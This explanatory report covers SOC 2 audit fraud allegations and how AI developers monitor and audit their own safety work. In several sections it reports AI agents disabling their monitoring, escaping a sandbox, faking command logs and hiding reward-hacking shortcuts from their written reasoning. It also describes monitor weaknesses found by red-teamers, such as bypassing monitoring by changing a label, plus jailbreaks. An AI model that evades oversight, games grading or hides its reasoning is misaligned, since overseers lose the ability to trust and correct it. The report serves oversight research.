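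That reply explains a good deal. Professional standards prescribe most of the language in a clean opinion, so a shared sentence, even a faulty one, shows only that the reports had a common source, not that nobody tested the controls. The allegation that some conclusions were written before the period they covered had ended is harder to answer, but even an early draft could be innocent if auditors later ran the tests and corrected whatever was wrong.

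By Delve's own account, customers receive a draft report to edit, and "next" the licensed auditors test the controls. Delve does not make clear whether it or the auditor provides the draft.

In early April Delve apologized to its customers and conceded that it had grown fast and fallen short of its own standards, but it did not admit to any fabrication. Its statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, promised free repeat audits, the removal of some audit firms from its network and a halt to any automation that "interacts with audit workflows". The company also alleged that an attacker had bought its service under false pretenses, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign with fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. A theft would not make the reports any less genuine, but it would be a reason to check what the thief left out.

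The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". Inc. reported that several customers announced they were moving to rival platforms. These business decisions don't establish what Delve did.

As of early December 2026, no court or authority appears to have ruled on the allegations. One of the lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires contractors to train AI, also names Delve, which had handled compliance for another company in the case. A complaint is only one side's account, and a breach at a company with a SOC 2 report doesn't prove that the report was false.

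### One vendor in every role

Auditors' independence is under threat regardless of who is right about Delve. Auditors have long had some reason to please the clients who pay them, but an auditor who offends one client usually loses only that client's fee. Suppose a small accounting firm signs 300 SOC 2 reports a year, 270 of them for clients referred by a single software vendor. If the firm fails too many of those clients, the vendor can send future clients elsewhere, and the firm could lose 90% of its work. The vendor also wants its clients to pass, because it sells fast, successful certification.

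Collecting evidence and introducing an auditor each save the client time, and drafting the findings saves the auditor time. But if one vendor does all three, the auditor sees only the evidence the vendor collected, starts from the conclusion the vendor drafted, and depends on the vendor for future clients. Even an honest auditor could then miss a gap in the evidence. If the vendor also keeps the only log of the auditor's work, nobody else can reconstruct the examination. Three of the Siemens researchers had wanted to solve this problem by giving such a log to a third party.

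Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts that create these pressures. Some let the vendor sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client or change the examination fee on its own. Others set the auditor's deadline, make the auditor pay for access to evidence, or forbid the auditor and vendor from criticizing each other. A guarantee of a clean report may break the profession's advertising rules, and an accountant can't avoid those rules by having the vendor make the guarantee. If no safeguard addresses a serious threat to independence, the accountant should turn down the work.

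A low price can be another warning sign. DeepDelver says Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the test, it would pay only $30 an hour. However, Delve had raised more than $30 million from investors and may have been selling at a loss to win customers, as startups often do.

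The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

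The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the rechecks. Software companies also differ from factories. Still, the result suggests a remedy for SOC 2: large customers would pay into a fund that picks the accountant. Small suppliers could keep the software that gathers their evidence, but they would lose the cheap package deal and might wait longer for a report.

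### Where a reader could catch a false report

Customers could easily expose some false claims by asking for proof. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform let new clients publish a full page of security measures before they had done any work, and that more than half of the measures on one such page were still missing at the end. If half of the claims on a page are false, a customer who asks for proof of five at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one false claim. IANS advises companies to check five to ten claims on their own pages in this way.

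The report itself offers other clues. A Type II report on six months of operation can't be sound if the accountant finished the tests in the second month. AAFCPAs' *Understanding SOC Automation* (2026) lists generic descriptions of controls, insufficient evidence and poor handling of exceptions among the common faults. Readers can also look up the accountant in the profession's own quality reviews. Rubbinaccio's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026) identified 261 SOC 2 audit firms in 24,041 records of these reviews. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells competing software, but anybody can repeat the search.

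Comparing SOC 2 reports would expose copied work, but most readers can't compare them. Accountants restrict the reports to readers with a proper understanding of the service, and a customer may have only one report from a given firm. A comparison of 494 reports became possible only because they were leaked.

Readers also have little reason to examine a report closely. A purchasing manager who needs a SOC 2 report on file before signing a contract meets that requirement as soon as the PDF arrives. Reading it carefully takes hours and may delay a purchase that colleagues want. If the supplier later loses personal data, much of the harm falls on the people it describes, who never saw the report.

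The companies being examined may not check either. DeepDelver admits that the author's employer adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. The employer was reassured by the well-known startups on Delve's client list. If those startups reasoned the same way, the client list was no evidence that anyone had checked.

### What the accounting profession has done

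The AICPA's concerns about fast SOC 2 reports predate the accusations against Delve. In the February 2026 article on "fast and easy" reports, a member of the institute's SOC 2 working group said template reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". He works for a firm that competes with the cheap providers, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees. The profession therefore has a commercial interest in the issue as well as an interest in protecting standards. It has not opposed the software itself, and the AICPA official maintained that most SOC 2 reports are sound.

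In April the AICPA published *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), guidance on business arrangements with software vendors. The AICPA's strongest tool is peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of a firm's work, normally every three years. In May it warned reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, the reviewer may select about five SOC 2 examinations by different partners and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm ignored each client's circumstances, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or pay an outsider to review finished reports.

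The institute planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on June 1, 2026. Firms are reviewed every three years, so only about a sixth would come up in the first six months, and any effect will take time to appear. Peer review doesn't cover accountants who never enrolled or people who falsely present themselves as accountants, though state authorities can act against both. The AICPA's code binds its members, not software vendors, most of which aren't accounting firms.

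Comparing five reports should catch an accountant who signs the same template for every client. It would work less well against a vendor that did no testing but had a language model write each client a different report, with its own risks, sample sizes and a few minor exceptions. To catch that, a peer reviewer would have to pick a control and test it on the client's own systems.

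## AI developers that use AI to watch their own safety work

An outside accountant signs a SOC 2 report, but the companies that build the most advanced AI mostly check their own safety procedures, and they increasingly use their own models to do it. These procedures include testing a model before release, limiting who can copy it and reviewing the data used to train it. Engineers can violate them, and so can AI agents, which are models that write code or run experiments with little supervision.

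### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes safety goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, due January 1, 2027, is to move toward an "eyes on everything" state. The company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI" (Anthropic, 2026). It wants to prevent theft and sabotage of its models, know that nobody has manipulated their training, and ensure that they follow Claude's Constitution, its public document on how Claude should behave.

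The goal goes further than ordinary security logging. Anthropic's (2026) web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety rules, still lists plans from October 2024 to gather its main security logs in one place and to detect access to model weights automatically. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Logs like these record who opened which file. To monitor development as well, the system would presumably need to read records of who started each training run, what data and settings they used, who approved the run, what the safety tests found and what the agents did.

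A review that Anthropic carried out in 2024 gives an idea of what such a system could catch. After a year under the policy, the company found a few places where it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of safety tests three days late.
- It replaced a test named in the policy without updating the policy, which by one reading required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
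- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk, but concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

A script that compares two dates would have caught the late tests. A language model that read the test code alongside the policy could probably have flagged the replaced test and the missing techniques before the results were final. It could also have flagged the safety margin, but an alert would not have solved that problem, because Anthropic found that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its methods.

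After the review, Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but a monitor would report fewer late tests afterward even if nobody worked faster, so the central records need to include changes to the rules.

As one part of its internal monitoring, Anthropic now signs all text that passes between its models and its internal systems. It also has a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. Signing has revealed one rare, harmless glitch. These checks matter for the larger plan because monitoring an agent's work requires knowing that the record is genuine and which model produced it.

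It may be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because "moving toward" comprehensive monitoring has no obvious end point and the public version of the roadmap gives no figure for how much activity the records must cover. Anthropic withholds some details from the public, partly to avoid helping attackers. It shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

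### What the monitoring would mean for staff

"Concerning behavior" is much vaguer than a missing approval. An engineer who downloads hundreds of files late at night may be stealing them, working to a deadline, or collecting evidence that a manager broke a safety rule.

Since few employees are thieves or saboteurs, most alerts about people will be false. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of a company's 4,000 employees each month puts 20 innocent people under suspicion. A false alarm about a software change wastes a reviewer's time, but one about a person can damage a career, especially if colleagues hear of it.

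Employees who want to report a breach need particular protection. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated anti-retaliation policy that gives staff more ways to report violations of its safety rules and lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation. Employees are less likely to ask informally if the manager their question concerns can look up which documents they opened beforehand.

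Airlines dealt with a similar problem by letting only a gatekeeper identify a flight's crew. An AI developer could do the same for alerts about skipped tests or late approvals, where the aim is to fix the procedure, but not for a theft in progress, when the security team needs a name immediately. The company could keep one set of records but give the security team and the people who review safety procedures different access to it. It would also need someone outside management to receive alerts about senior executives, who can otherwise approve their own exceptions.

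### The training-data check that Anthropic stopped running

Developers shape a model's behavior in a late stage of training called post-training, using example answers and scores known as rewards. Mistakes in the examples or scores can teach the model behavior the developer didn't intend. If a scoring program gives high marks to answers that flatter the user with falsehoods, the model will learn to flatter, even if honesty is one of the company's stated principles.

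In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of systematically checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for "egregious inconsistencies" with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). In October it announced that it no longer ran the check routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent re-run on a sample of training data flagged nothing.

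U.S. Bank stopped its tests below the alert threshold because they kept finding suspicious transactions that it didn't have enough staff to handle. Anthropic had a much better reason to stop, and it disclosed the decision, but the strength of that reason depends on how well its check worked. The training data may contain very few serious violations, the check may have been too weak to find them, or it may have worked well but only repeated what other reviewers had done.

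The overlap with existing reviews would be some evidence of how well those reviews work if Anthropic gave the number of violations. If the AI check found 30 and the existing reviews had already caught all of them, those reviews would probably catch at least 90% of the violations that the AI check can recognize. If it found only three, all already caught, the existing reviews could be catching as few as 37%. Neither calculation covers violations that both would overlook, and the AI check will miss violations that Claude doesn't recognize because it misunderstands its own Constitution.

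The clean re-run has similar limits. If it covered 10,000 examples and the check would have caught any violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. If the check catches only half of the violations, the true rate could be as high as about 600 in a million.

Planting violations in the data would distinguish between these explanations. Someone outside the team that runs the check could write 50 examples that clearly conflict with the Constitution, some crude and some subtle, and mix them into a copy of the data that nobody will use for training. The AI check and the existing reviewers would then both examine the copy, with nothing to indicate which examples were planted.

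| AI check catches | Existing reviews catch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | The data probably contain few such violations, and the AI check is redundant. |
| Most | Few | The data probably contain few such violations, but the AI check is worth keeping in case that changes. |
| Few | Most | The AI check is weak, and the company loses little by stopping it. |
| Few | Few | Nobody knows whether the data are clean. |

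The last row is the dangerous one, and without planted violations it would look the same as the first. Developers would also need to repeat the test, because a check that is redundant this year may not be after the training data has doubled or the best human reviewers have left.

Anthropic already uses a version of this method elsewhere. It tests its assessments of Claude's behavior on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave, though "not as extensively as we had intended". The roadmap now has no goal under the heading of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), as Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. However, the "eyes on everything" goal also covers adherence to the Constitution, and Anthropic has promised to publish more on its plans for alignment.

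### Testing whether a safeguard works

Anthropic has clearer evidence for an AI system that directly tests a safeguard, in this case a set of classifiers. These are programs that screen conversations to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses in the classifiers.

Anthropic made 24 comparisons between its automated tester and these outsiders, covering eight questions for each of three generations of the classifiers. The automated tester beat the best human entry in 23 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

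This result is much easier to interpret than the lack of findings from the training-data check, because human testers had already found real weaknesses that Anthropic could compare with the system's findings. In February, Anthropic had also written down its criterion for success: the internal findings had to be more substantial overall than those from the bounty. However, the company ran and judged the comparison itself, and the 24 comparisons are not fully independent because they cover the same eight questions three times each. Even so, winning 23 of them is hard to attribute to luck.

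A monitor that reads logs can confirm that a classifier was switched on all month, while the automated tester shows whether the classifier blocks what it should. The tester also helps Anthropic find weaknesses earlier, but the safeguard improves only if someone fixes them.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehavior, either by reading it themselves or by using another model. Google does not penalize a model for what it writes there, because a penalty could change what the model writes without changing what it does.

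*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, such as by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

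| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, while its solutions were getting worse. If the signs of shortcuts are a fair guide to their number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. The model didn't mention about 11 of the first 100, or about 46 of the 126. The number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop is much larger because it measures words, not shortcuts, and the model may have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

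Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall. One small run and one comparison are too little evidence to tell how large the effect would be in a production model.

For control monitoring, how Google found the error matters as much as the error's effect on the model. The passage Cheng quotes describes only the effect. If an automatic check compared the run's settings with Google's policy and raised an alert, the monitoring worked, though perhaps late. If a researcher happened to notice something odd in the results, Google was lucky, and other runs may contain the same mistake.

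A fixed rule could catch much of this without AI by refusing to start a run if a penalty applies to the reasoning. But the rule would have to check what the scoring program actually receives, because a software error could send the program the reasoning even when it is set to score only final answers. Central records of the kind Anthropic plans would help, since an investigator who found one faulty run could search for every other run that used the same code.

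A monitor can still learn a lot from reading a model's reasoning, since the model in this episode mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end. But the developer also needs to examine the finished work, because that is where the increase in shortcuts was visible.

### Coverage, speed and human review

Developers use monitoring both to catch individual violations and to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* cited monitoring as part of the evidence that the company's models had no consistent dangerous goals, and considered whether the models could distort that evidence through deception. In its 2026 roadmap, Anthropic argues that its behavioral tests and monitoring together are enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low, though not negligible.

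An argument like this depends on how much of the models' work the monitor covers, how soon it checks that work, and how many of its alerts people read. The "eyes on everything" goal includes no targets for these, though they make a big difference. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, and 20 of them involve a serious rule breach. The records cover 90% of tasks, the AI monitor flags 80% of the breaches in the records, and people read a quarter of the alerts.

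| Stage | Breaches remaining |
|---|---|
| In the agents' work | 20 |
| In the records | 18 |
| Flagged by the monitor | about 14 |
| Read by a person | about 4 |

A manager who heard of four breaches in a million tasks might reasonably feel reassured, although the true number was 20. An outsider could correct the figure if the company published the three percentages.

The first percentage can be low even if the monitor works perfectly, because someone may run an agent outside the usual system. *anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes Anthropic as saying it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its standard ones. These controls also protect the monitoring, since an agent with non-standard settings may not leave the usual records.

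Faster checks tend to be less thorough. In its 2024 plans for monitoring customers, Anthropic described quick checks that run while a model is writing and more thorough ones that run afterward. A small, cheap model could scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The same arrangement could work for the company's own agents, but a thorough check the next morning is useful only if the problem can wait. A missing approval on a test report could wait that long. If an agent is deleting the only copy of some data, even an alert after ten minutes comes too late, so the company needs a control that blocks the action or holds it until a person approves it.

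Human review is the most expensive of the three, so companies have a strong reason to reduce it. Anthropic aims by January 1, 2027 to have a system that investigates attacks by outsiders who misuse Claude. The system would work with "minimal or no human involvement" and start with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If Anthropic treated internal alerts the same way, people would need to read a random sample of the alerts the AI had closed, for the same reason that banks should check the sanctions alerts a model clears.

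Agents can also interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Dragan and Popa report a better result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did not sabotage monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Those tests are reassuring about the situations Google thought to create, but agents at work will meet others. Changes to a monitor should therefore require approval from people, and agents should not be able to give that approval for them.

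### Do people still understand the monitoring?

More than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives from 13 countries contributed to a research agenda after a conference in Singapore in May 2026. One of their concerns was that developers are handing oversight of AI, including some safety testing, to other AI. A developer that does this may gradually stop understanding how its own risk management works. The contributors regarded this as a serious risk factor for losing control of AI, and wanted more research on how to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy.

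The accountants at AccComp lost their understanding of depreciation in much the same way. An AI developer could lose more basic knowledge, namely which of its safety rules anyone is checking. Suppose one model writes the tests, a second runs them, a third reads the results and a fourth summarizes them for managers. Each step may work well on its own. But if the second model skips a test that keeps crashing and doesn't report it, managers may still read that every completed test was passed, and there may be no employee who knows enough about the process to ask how many tests should have been run.

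Using a monitor from the same model family as the models it checks adds to the problem. Anthropic wants to detect manipulation of its training by AI models as well as by people. If Claude reads the records, it may share blind spots with the models it is monitoring. A model from another company would be more independent, but the developer would have to show a competitor its most sensitive work. One of the developer's own older models, or a simple fixed rule where that is enough, might be a more realistic second check.

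The main reply to the Singapore concern is that people could not do this work themselves. If a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours a day, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would be slower than the software, and their attention would probably wander because almost everything they read would be harmless. Anthropic increasingly relies on its models to write high-stakes code, and expects the models might fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Google reports that parts of its AI research are also becoming automated, though people remain involved.

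The reply makes a convincing case for using AI to read everything, because an imperfect monitor is clearly better than nobody looking. But people can understand how the monitoring works without reading everything themselves. Four people could check 200 of those 100,000 tasks each day. They would probably miss a rare act of sabotage, but they would learn what ordinary work looks like, what the monitor tends to misjudge and which records are missing.

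Once a quarter, a company could also choose a recent training run and ask two employees to find out from the original records, without AI help, who approved the run, which safety tests it required and whether each test took place. If they can't do this in a few days, the company is relying on a monitor that its staff can no longer check.

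## Outside checks on AI developers' internal monitoring

A developer's figures about its own monitoring can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored. But in July 2026, models in one of its internal hacking tests escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not detect the attack because they did not run on those tests.

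An outsider who had only the 0.1% figure would not have known to ask about the tests. Someone with more access might have, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board, an outside assessor who works inside the company, or an auditor who visits periodically.

### Why incident counts don't answer the question

A 2026 study of 480 AI incidents found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. The 5% is not a detection rate, because incidents that a company catches and fixes quietly never enter the data. If a monitor detects an agent deleting files and an engineer restores them within the hour, nobody outside the company is likely to hear about it.

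If monitoring had caught another 1,000 incidents that companies fixed without publicity, it would have detected 1,024 of 1,480, or 69%. If it had caught only 20 such incidents, the rate would be 44 of 500, or about 9%. The study's figures are consistent with either case. The data also omit incidents that nobody has noticed, which would lower the rate. To estimate the real rate, someone would need access to the companies' alerts and a way to find incidents the monitor missed.

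### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal audit is routine at banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could set it up. The head of the audit team reports to the board, which makes it harder for managers to suppress findings about their own work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance.

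A company must first decide what the auditors will examine. Gomez and colleagues place monitoring of AI use at the "system level", along with access controls and incident response. Auditors at this level test whether the logs capture what matters, whether alerts lead to action and whether staff can contain a problem in practice. Auditors could also examine the models themselves, but those findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways to trick a model. Auditing only the company's decision-making is cheapest, but it can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents but had left known weaknesses unpatched.

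Employees know the systems best and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company. But outsiders may not trust the company to audit itself, and an engineer who moves into audit could be checking a monitor they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may want to sell the company other services.

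Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed approach, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. The company could then restrict the most sensitive files to its own auditors, but the specialists would have to rely on what those auditors told them. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in 2025, it relied mainly on the company's answers about a list of detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

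Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so around three could appear between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take safety staff away from their work for interviews and document requests. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

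Continuous auditing, which AT&T tried on its telephone bills, would find problems sooner and spare staff many of these requests. But it is expensive to build, and few internal auditors have the skills to run it. Gomez and colleagues also raise the problem of "infinite regress," in which an automated auditor checks an automated monitor and something else must then check the auditor.

In practice, the chain of checks can end with a test simple enough for a person to do by hand. An auditor could write 20 fake agent records that plainly break a rule, feed them to the monitor and count the alerts. The auditor doesn't need to understand how the monitor works. However, the test covers only violations that someone thought of.

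The conclusions an auditor can draw also depend on what the company lets them see. Policies and organization charts show what the company intends. Interviews and incident records show what staff do, and logs and code show whether automated controls work. Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors who can't get the technical material should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

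Even a thorough internal audit may be of little use to outsiders, because the findings go to the board and the public learns about a weak monitor only if the company chooses to publish them.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Embedded assessors work for an outside organization but have roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessors start with how developers monitor their agents, what the agents can do, and whether the models behave as intended.

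Assessors would check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how accurate the monitors are, and whether alerts reach a suitable reviewer in time. They would test whether an agent can escape its sandbox or obtain passwords and computing power that its task doesn't require. They would also look for signs of scheming in versions of a model saved during training, because these signs can appear partway through and no longer be visible in the finished model.

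Charnock and colleagues describe the first pilot, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and found several new weaknesses:

- Anthropic monitored only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, its programming agent. Changing one setting removed the label, and the traffic then bypassed the monitor.
- The monitoring missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task.
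- Simple jailbreaks, which are messages that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, reliably fooled the monitors, even when their instructions warned of the attack.

METR called the labeling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An outsider who could only send questions to the finished model could not have found it. As with the clearinghouse payments at TD Bank, the unlabeled traffic never reached the monitor, so a better monitor would not have helped.

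OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied the code and the monitors' instructions and interviewed about a dozen staff. The two tried to estimate what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring. They too found new vulnerabilities, which they described to OpenAI in a 61-page internal report.

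These pilots are good evidence that assessors with insiders' access find problems that developers had missed. They don't show how common such problems are, since each pilot covered one company for three weeks. They also tested some parts of the monitoring much more than others. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's account of the Anthropic pilot mentions no test of how people handled the alerts. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the stages in which software summarizes alerts and people review them. It also sometimes changes its filters without measuring whether they now miss more violations. At U.S. Bank and TD Bank, much of the trouble came from what managers did about alerts, so assessors should probably examine how AI developers handle alerts next.

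Developers' accuracy figures for their monitors also depend on how hard the tested model tries to hide its behavior. When Anthropic tested a monitor it uses during training, the monitor reliably detected about 90% of known cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Anthropic then let a model rewrite the hacks repeatedly while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them fell below the threshold for a serious alert. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, which is reasonable for now because a model in training doesn't normally see the monitor's reasoning. An assessor could check whether that remains true.

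### Using AI to search the records

METR and Redwood Research also investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the records of the agents' activity were unreliable. About 10% of the activity was missing, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used techniques for faking the record of the commands they ran. METR has since argued that companies should treat their logging tools as security-critical, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

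The records were also too long to read in full, with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages the agents had posted on a message board. At ten seconds each, the messages alone would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The on-site work took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators could not question the model involved.

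Assessors who work inside a developer will probably need AI to search its internal records too, because a small team is unlikely to cover them any other way. Being able to search everything would also make it harder for an employee to hide a problem by steering the assessors toward harmless documents.

But the assessors, like the developer, would then need to know whether their AI misses things. The developer's own model may miss the same things as the monitor, and few developers would let a competitor's model read their records. An easy first test is whether the search finds the incidents that assessors already know about from interviews. If it misses several of those, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

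### Whether embedded assessors can be independent

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, and that METR will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

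Some redaction is necessary because publishing a monitor's weaknesses would help people evade it. Charnock and colleagues want the assessor to keep editorial control and to tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

An assessor that owns no shares in a developer and takes no fees from it still depends on the developer for access. AI companies have also given METR tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could allow a developer to withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause might help persuade companies to join a first trial, but in a permanent arrangement it would let a company leave just before an embarrassing report.

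In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. On November 16, the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors credible, but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. As one of the four assessors, Apollo has an interest in the outcome, but it also knows what the work requires.

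Developers worry that outside assessors may overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor. Assessors are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce these risks by requiring assessors to use company laptops, work in supervised rooms, and wait for a set period before joining a competitor.

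Employees might also censor themselves around assessors or move awkward conversations to channels the assessors can't see, as Charnock and colleagues note. Assessors who stay for years may learn about those channels, but they may also grow friendly with the people they assess. To counter this, the assessors' colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings.

Speed would be one clear advantage of a permanent presence over the pilots. Rein and Kaufman published their account on October 22, but it described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood three months earlier, on July 21, and the company was already changing the system during the exercise. The delay affected the public more than OpenAI, which could act on the internal report sooner.

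### Periodic outside audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The levels are useful because "audited" can otherwise describe checks of very different depth. An auditor who reads the monitoring policy and interviews two managers learns much less than one who sends test traffic through the monitor.

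An auditor who visits once a year needs less of the company's time than a permanent team, and standard procedures make it easier to compare one year with the next. But a company that knows the date of the visit can tidy its records beforehand. Food and drug inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced, which would be harder at an AI developer that has to vet each visitor and prepare secure equipment.

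In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra objects that it is too early to talk about "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. An auditor who certified a developer as safe would have no agreed test to base that opinion on.

This is a strong objection to auditing a developer's overall safety, but a weaker one to auditing its monitoring. An auditor can check a claim such as "People read at least half of our serious alerts within a day" by counting. In Apollo's similar design for embedded evaluations, evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. An auditor who confirmed such a claim would still not know whether the model was dangerous, and would have to say so in the report.

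The table compares the three arrangements as their supporters describe them. A particular contract could make any of them weaker.

| | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, including logs and code | Reports to the board, but works for the company | From yearly audits to continuous tests |
| Embedded assessors | Close to that of an employee | Outside employer, but the company controls access | Can notice changes as they happen if they stay permanently |
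| Periodic outside audit | Whatever the agreement allows | Outside firm, often chosen and paid by the company | Often once a year |

The arrangements could also support each other, with internal auditors running daily tests and embedded assessors checking whether those tests work and publishing what they find. The main limit is that few organizations are qualified to do the outside work. METR already has a team at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI.

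### What laws and promises require

California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, and give staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company.

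New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires a more detailed framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the requirement starts in 2028.

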